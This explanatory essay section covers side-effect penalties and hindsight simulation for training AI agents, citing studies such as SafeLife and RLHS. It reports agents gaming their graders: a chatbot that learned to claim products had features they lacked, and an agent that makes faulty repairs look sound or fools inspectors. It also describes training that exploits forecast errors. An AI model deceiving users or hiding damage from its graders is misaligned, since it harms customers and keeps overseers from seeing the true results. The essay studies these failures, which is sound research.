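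Even with a long rollout, the penalty can fall on the wrong action. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper describes an agent that must open a door to leave a house. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With a baseline that restarts at every step, the agent receives the penalty when it opens the door, because the simulation of doing nothing afterwards includes the wind. Once the door is open, the broken vase becomes the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The paper therefore recommends running the baseline from the start of the episode. But with that baseline, an agent may put a rescued vase back on the belt. Closing the door and returning the vase both cancel an earlier effect, and the penalty does not depend on which of them people would want.

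### From grid worlds to language-model agents

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to much larger worlds with a single, automatically generated auxiliary goal. They used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules, so a small disturbance can spread for a long time. In the task where new cells appeared at random, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary PPO agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. In the other three tasks, it caused about 28% to 75% of the ordinary agent's side effects, and it earned less reward in one of them. If the penalty was too heavy, the agent stopped moving.

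The game benchmark in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) includes damage that develops after the agent has finished. When a run ends, the simulator continues for 1,000 steps without the agent and compares the result with a world in which the agent never acted. Wainwright and Eckersley recommend this score only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to avoid those particular effects instead of side effects in general. They also point out that doing nothing can be a dangerous baseline, since for an agent that is driving a car it means letting go of the wheel.

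*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a side-effect penalty on language-model agents that do one another favours, some of which can harm an absent team. The penalty reduced the share of these risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the reduction in harm came from agents helping less. The researchers also tested an automatic check that reported errors further downstream. Their results suggest that such reports can help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so. A report can help this way only if the error appears while the agents are still working.

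Developers also correct the reward for specific problems, as Cursor did with Composer's habit of putting off risky edits. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives another example, a penalty for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper calls such incremental correction tedious and notes that it misses side effects the designer neither foresaw nor observed. A designer could easily fail to foresee or observe a slow leak. The user may miss it too, because an agent's apparent success can reassure people while harmful side effects go unnoticed, as *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) warns.

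### Simulating the aftermath

A developer can also simulate the 150 days after the job and show the result to whoever grades the agent. *RLHS* applies this approach to advice and tests it most thoroughly in a simulated shop. A chatbot knows the features of three products, and the customer has to ask about them and then decide whether to buy one. In ordinary training, the customer rates the service right after deciding. In hindsight training, a language model first simulates what happens next, so the customer learns whether the product meets their requirement before rating the service.

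The researchers measured how well customers actually did. Buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable product scores up to 1, depending on how its price compares with the cheapest suitable one. The first two rows of the table come from simulated customers and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The remaining rows come from a study with 200 people and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

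| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: rating, from −1 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: actual benefit | −0.71 | +0.18 |
| People: satisfaction before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: satisfaction after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: actual benefit | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| People: rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

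The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that products had features they lacked. People liked both chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought.

The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. When the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small chatbot's own model, the actual benefit fell only from +0.18 to +0.12. They explain that the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by creating false hopes.

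That independence would be harder to achieve for the maintenance agent. In the shop, the simulator mostly reveals facts already recorded in a table of every product's true features, but no such table exists for a botched joint. The agent can gain by describing the joint as sound if the simulator relies on its report, or by making the joint look sound if the simulator relies on photographs.

The simulation also has a cutoff. *RLHS* derives almost the same limit on the error from stopping early as the one for extended training episodes. At γ = 0.99 per day, even a simulation that is correct until it stops would therefore also need to cover nearly 690 days to keep that error below 1 unit.

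Current language models make many errors when they simulate software over several steps. *CTE-Bench* (2026) tests how well four models predict the changed responses of a software service. When the models were given the correct earlier responses, they predicted 54% to 62% of the changed ones exactly. When they had to build on their own earlier predictions, they got only 25% to 33% right. A simulator predicting what a clean-up job will do to customer records a week from now also has to build on its own earlier predictions.

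### Teaching agents to predict consequences

Several projects train agents to predict the effects of their actions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) first trains a model to predict the next state of its environment, then trains it on tasks. The resulting agents scored 6.9 and 5.7 points higher on two benchmarks than agents trained only on the tasks. *TAPO* (2026) trains prediction and task performance together, using the environment's responses from ordinary training runs as the prediction targets.

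Better task scores don't prove that the agent understands consequences. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) points out that the gains could also come from other effects of the extra training. Since both methods learn from what the environment returns during a run, they provide no examples of a leak that starts 150 days after the run ends, and an agent that could predict such a leak would still need a reason to prevent it.

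*JANUS* (2026) trains a separate guard model on simulated runs to recognise delayed risks from the early part of a run. The guard intervenes before the agent carries out an unsafe action. In four sets of tests, it made attacks succeed less often, and the agents remained useful for harmless tasks. Those tests measured only attacks on agents, so they don't show whether a guard could foresee an agent's own mistakes when the harm is slow to appear.

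### When training finds the forecast's errors

All these methods use a forecast in place of some consequences that nobody has observed. Even delayed grading does this, because grading on day 160 amounts to forecasting zero damage after that day.

A wrong forecast of an action's consequences can lead to worse choices than no forecast. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) gave three language models notes about what would follow each action they were considering. Notes with the true next observation improved the accuracy of their choices by 8 to 11 percentage points. Notes that reversed the true outcome lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 9.8 points compared with no notes. Predictions the models wrote themselves had no effect.

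Training makes the problem worse because it searches for actions that score well, and some actions score well only because the forecast is wrong about them. Suppose 100 different shortcuts each gain 1 unit and cause 10 units of damage. The forecasts of damage are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 4 units. The lowest of 100 such forecasts is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, which is about $10 - 2.5 \times 4 = 0$ units of damage. That shortcut scores about +1, so training settles on it without the agent deceiving anybody. With more shortcuts to try, training would find even larger errors.

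An agent that can influence the information a forecaster receives can also cause errors in the forecasts. For example, it can plaster over a joint before the inspector arrives, or use a sealant that holds for only a week.

The developer can reduce both problems by inspecting a random sample of real buildings months later and retraining the forecaster on the results. The agent can keep training in the meantime, with the current forecaster grading new jobs. If the agent has settled on one bad shortcut, the sample will contain many examples of it, and the forecaster can learn how much damage it causes. But inspections within a year of the job would still miss the shortcut that causes a leak after five years.
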